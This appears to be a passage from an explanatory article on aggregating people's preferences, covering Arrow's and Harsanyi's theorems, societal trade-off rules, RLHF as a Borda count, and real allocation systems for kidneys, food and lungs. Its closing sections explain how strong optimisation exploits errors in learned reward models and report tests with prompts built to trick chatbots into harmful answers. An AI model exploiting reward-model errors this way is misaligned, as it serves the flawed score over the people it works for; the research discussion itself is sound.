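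- Unanimity: if everyone prefers F to G, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks F against G depends only on how each member ranks F against G.
- Non-dictatorship: no single member's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, so they can't take into account how strongly anyone prefers F to G, or whether one member cares more than another. The independence condition also excludes indirect evidence of how strong a preference is. If Ruth ranks nine other patients between F and G, she probably sees a bigger difference between F and G than someone who ranks them next to each other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes an argument by Pearce that the choice between two options must depend on more than people's preferences between those two. If Pearce is right, independence is the condition to give up.

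Allowing comparisons between people makes further rules possible. It can be enough to say that one person is worse off than another, or gains more from a change. One such rule ranks options by a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility must take this form if each person, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility (the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) and the group follows any unanimous preference or indifference.

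The theorem does not determine how much each person should count. For Ruth, Omar and Lena, any such sum gives a group rate of

(*k*₁ × 1 + *k*₂ × 1.5 + *k*₃ × 6) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃)

where each *k* is the number of points that person's scale gives to a life year. If a life year is worth one point to everyone, the rate is 2.83. If a dependant is worth one point to everyone, it is 1.64. If everyone has one point to divide between the two, it is 1.88. All three are sums of the kind Harsanyi described, and they disagree about who should get the kidney.

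To choose between them, the hospital would need to know whether a life year matters as much to Lena as it does to Ruth, and their choices between patients do not show that. This may not be the right question. Harsanyi was combining the welfare of people affected by a decision, but the committee members are judging what should happen to somebody else, so Lena may care more intensely than Ruth without deserving more say.

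### Medians that contradict one another

A hospital weighing several features needs a trade-off rate for each pair, and the rates must be consistent with one another. Suppose three committee members also care about waiting time, and each gives coherent answers.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years per dependant | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Years of waiting per life year | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
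| Years of waiting per dependant | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

By the median answers, a dependant is worth 2 life years and a life year is worth 2 years of waiting, which implies that a dependant is worth 4 years of waiting. But when people are asked directly how many years of waiting a dependant is worth, the median answer is 8. If one patient has a dependant and another has none but has waited 6 years longer, the 8-year figure favours the first patient and the 4-year figure favours the second.

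Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) described this problem for environmental damage in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*. They wanted society to agree on rates such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline, so that governments could set taxes and companies would know what to cut first. The median is attractive because one extreme answer can't move it far. It also gives people no reason to lie about their preferred rate when there is only one rate to settle.

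The repair is to fit one consistent set of rates that stays as close as possible to everybody's answers. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, measure closeness with logarithms. Their rule minimises

Σ |log *t* − log *t*ᵢ|

where *t* is a group rate, *t*ᵢ is person *i*'s answer, and the sum runs over all people and all pairs of features. The group's rates must also multiply correctly. With base-2 logarithms, the distance between two rates is the number of doublings that separates them, so 2 is two doublings from 8.

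| Life years per dependant | Waiting per life year | Waiting per dependant | Consistent? | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | No | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes | 8 |

No consistent set scores below 8. The rule removes the contradiction but leaves three sets tied, so the hospital would need some other reason to choose among them. A geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three answers) breaks the tie by giving 2, 2 and 4. Geometric means of coherent answers are always consistent with each other, but unlike medians, they don't protect against exaggeration. If the third member claimed that a dependant was worth 4,000 life years instead of 4, the geometric mean would rise from 2 to 20, while the median would stay at 2.

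The rule uses logarithms because plain differences depend on the units. In the researchers' environmental example, a rule that minimises plain differences makes a gallon of gasoline as bad as 1.5 bags of trash. Measuring cleared forest in smaller units changes the answer to 2 bags, even though no one's preferences have changed and the comparison doesn't involve forest. The researchers prove that, under a slightly strengthened condition, the logarithmic rule is the only one of its type that avoids this problem and still picks the median when there are only two things to compare.

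Linked questions cause similar problems well beyond exchange rates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) considers linked judgments in general and finds that only a few of the usual rules guarantee a consistent result: dictatorship, choosing the most common complete set of answers, and distance-based rules like this one.

The choice of which features to list can also change the result, and none of these rules determines that choice. Conitzer and colleagues imagine splitting gasoline's harm into global warming and energy dependence. For a gallon, three voters rate the two harms at 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1 bags of trash. The median for each harm is 1, so a gallon is as bad as 2 bags. But if the voters rate gasoline as a whole, their answers are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3.

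They also suggest that experts teach voters the relevant facts and leave the voters to set the rate. That would bring the result closer to an aggregate of informed preferences, although the experts would influence it through what they chose to teach.

### What preference training does with disagreement

Companies that train chatbots also combine people's preferences, mostly without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's pooled choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

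*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model with enough data and no restriction on its form ranks options by their Borda count, a score from an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda count is how often people prefer it to the other options, on average.

Suppose a reward model learns from Ruth, Omar and Lena's comparisons of A and B alone. Two of the three prefer A, so the model ranks A first. Now add two patients who also have two dependants but would gain only 7 and 6 years. Ruth and Omar rank A first and B second, while Lena ranks B first and A last. If each person compares every pair once, A wins 6 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7 of 9. The model now ranks B above A, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

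*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting near-copies of an answer as separate rivals is a particular hazard for language models, which can express one answer in many slightly different ways. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but somebody then has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

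The extra patients also give Ruth a reason to lie. If she pretended to rank B last, B would win only 5 of its 9 comparisons and A would return to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate chatbot answers could have the same incentive.

In another example, the majority's mild preference defeats a minority's strong one. A college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well off, and most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information raises utility by 10 points for each of the 20% of students who need it and lowers it by 1 point for each of the others. Average utility would rise by 1.2 points, but students would prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

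Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model fitted to pooled comparisons sometimes ranks option A above option B even though everyone prefers B. The model has to use the same few weights for all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit the others better. Fitting a linear function to each person separately and averaging the weights avoids this, provided each function fits that person's preferences, because an option that scores higher for everyone also has a higher average score.

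#### How much utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad the result can get. A method's distortion is the highest average utility anyone could have achieved, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They put everybody's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and let β stand for how reliably people choose the option they like more. If each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

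(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the utility they could have had. The bound is worse when people choose more reliably, because choices with fewer mistakes give less information about how strong their preferences are.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a lottery over options that no other lottery would beat in an average vote. For patients F, G and H it would give each a one-third chance, and between A and B it would always pick A. Standard RLHF does at least about twice as badly when β is large. When the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

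Those are worst cases, and people's actual disagreements may be milder. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the result against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can give different groups different answers, reduced this to 1.08. A chatbot or a café can do that, but a hospital has to choose one patient for each kidney, even when groups of voters disagree.

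#### One question per person or two

Average utility may also be the wrong aim. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everyone with an option worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is not enough to make such a choice in general, however many people answer, because it does not reveal how utilities vary across the population.

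If people's answers to a question split evenly, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each option. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. Asking each person a second, related question would reveal a divided population, because people who took one side on the first question would tend to take the corresponding side on the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

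Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison from each person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons cannot identify average utility in general. Both results can hold because Ge and colleagues assume that utility is linear, that researchers can ask about every possible trade-off, and that everyone's weights have the same overall length. This last assumption fixes how much each person counts, which Harsanyi's theorem left open.

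### Four systems built from many people's answers

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should spare. They fitted a linear model to each person's choices and averaged the models, so that a car could predict how the population would vote on a new dilemma. Anyone could take part, and visitors saw brief descriptions of the victims but were not told how crashes happen.

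The system was a demonstration, and visitors could not revise the combined rule. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, who helped run the original experiment, said its purpose was purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors were among those who proposed using the data to automate decisions.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, objected to averaging people's preferences. They analysed a population of two groups with opposing preferences and found that the smaller group wins less than its proportionate share of disputes even if everyone answers honestly. If people answer strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever their answers reach an equilibrium.

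#### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, so that the donors can swap. The matching program is designed to arrange as many transplants as possible, and often more than one set of matches reaches the maximum. Rachel Freedman and colleagues used public opinion to choose among these sets. Their project also supplied the eight patient types for the language-model comparison described earlier.

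The researchers first asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which facts about a patient should count in deciding who gets a kidney. The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* reports that most workers ruled out race, and that the researchers dropped dependants because people disagreed about whether to count them. Nearly 300 other workers then compared patients who differed in age, drinking and past cancer, knowing little else about them. The researchers combined all the answers into one set of weights, which the program used only to break ties. In simulations, the weights mostly affected patients whose blood type made them hard to match.

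Leaving out dependants had a large effect on the result before anyone estimated a weight. If dependants are not on the list, Ruth, Omar and Lena would all give the kidney to A, and Lena's disagreement would not appear in the data.

The team presented the tie-breaker as a proof of concept. Jana Schaich Borg, one of the researchers, told The Outline that the team hoped AI would expose biases for discussion and did not want it to replace human decisions. The workers did not get to review the rule derived from their answers.

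#### Food donations

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, gave its participants much more say. A non-profit organisation needed to decide which charities should receive donated food. The researchers worked with its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient charities, so all the participants had experience of the service, though each group knew a different part of it.

Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance and local poverty. They could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the model learned from their choices, and decide which should represent them. For each donation, each participant's model ranked the charities, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants also discussed how much voting power each group should have, whereas the other projects gave all respondents equal weight.

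Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident in their models and thought the process fairer, and that the resulting allocations were fairer. The exercise also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff had made decisions. The participants' views are better evidence of acceptance than a high score on held-out choices, although people who spend hours building a system may be inclined to approve of it.

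#### Lungs

The US lung allocation score has had the largest practical effect of the four. It adds up points for each patient with a linear formula. Officials based the weights partly on the attribute comparisons described earlier, which came from transplant professionals, patients and members of the public. The analytic hierarchy process turns each comparison into a ratio and derives one set of weights from all of a person's ratios, so it has the same consistency problem as societal trade-offs.

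Officials treated the answers as advice, and a committee made the final decision after also considering simulations of what different weights would do. The new system began in March 2023. Monitoring then showed that patients with blood type O were receiving fewer transplants than before, and officials changed the points for blood type that September.

Officials could justify that correction without asking the public again. The people who compared attributes could not have known how a given number of points for blood type would affect type O patients, and the officials learned this only from the results. This is why Zilberstein and colleagues ask people about outcomes instead of attributes.

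### Why strong optimisation finds the errors

An aggregate utility function will be slightly wrong even if the hospital chooses its method well, because of sampling error, careless answers and a formula that is too simple. Small errors may do little harm when a machine chooses between two patients. They matter more when it searches many options for the highest score, because an option can come top either by being good or through an error that inflates its score.

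Suppose options' true utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each learned score is the true utility plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows what to expect from the option with the highest learned score.

| Options searched | Learned score of the winner | True utility of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
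| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The average error over all options is zero, but the winner's error is positive and grows as the search expands. More searching still helps in this example because the errors are modest and unrelated to the options' features, but a wrong formula is more dangerous than errors of this kind.

Suppose the committee would count each of a patient's first two dependants as 1.5 life years and ignore any others. A machine learns a linear rule of 1.5 years per dependant from test patients who have at most two, and it predicts every choice between them correctly. The hospital then applies the rule to a national waiting list that includes a patient with eight dependants who would gain 3 years. The machine scores this patient at 15 and A at 12, while the committee would have scored the patient at 6. A longer list is more likely to contain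 such a patient, and the machine will select them because its error grows with each dependant beyond the second.

Chatbot training has the same weakness. Under the usual formula, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of e^(*s* × gap), where the gap is the difference in their learned rewards and *s* is the strength of the optimisation. If two answers start out equally likely and differ only in that one's reward is 0.1 too high, the chatbot chooses that answer 52% of the time at a strength of 1 and more than 99% of the time at a strength of 50. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in general, optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor beforehand. Developers limit this effect by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. A hospital could similarly refer patients unlike any in the survey to a committee.

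Another defence is to score answers cautiously where the data conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. When one of these models ranked answers by the bottom of the range, it ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and was two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness.

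That kind of caution suits cases where a high score may hide a serious harm, but it would make the college-admissions chatbot worse. Students disagree about the Pell Grant information, and the low end of its range of scores reflects the majority, who find it a nuisance. A cautious model would therefore also leave out the answer that low-income students most need.
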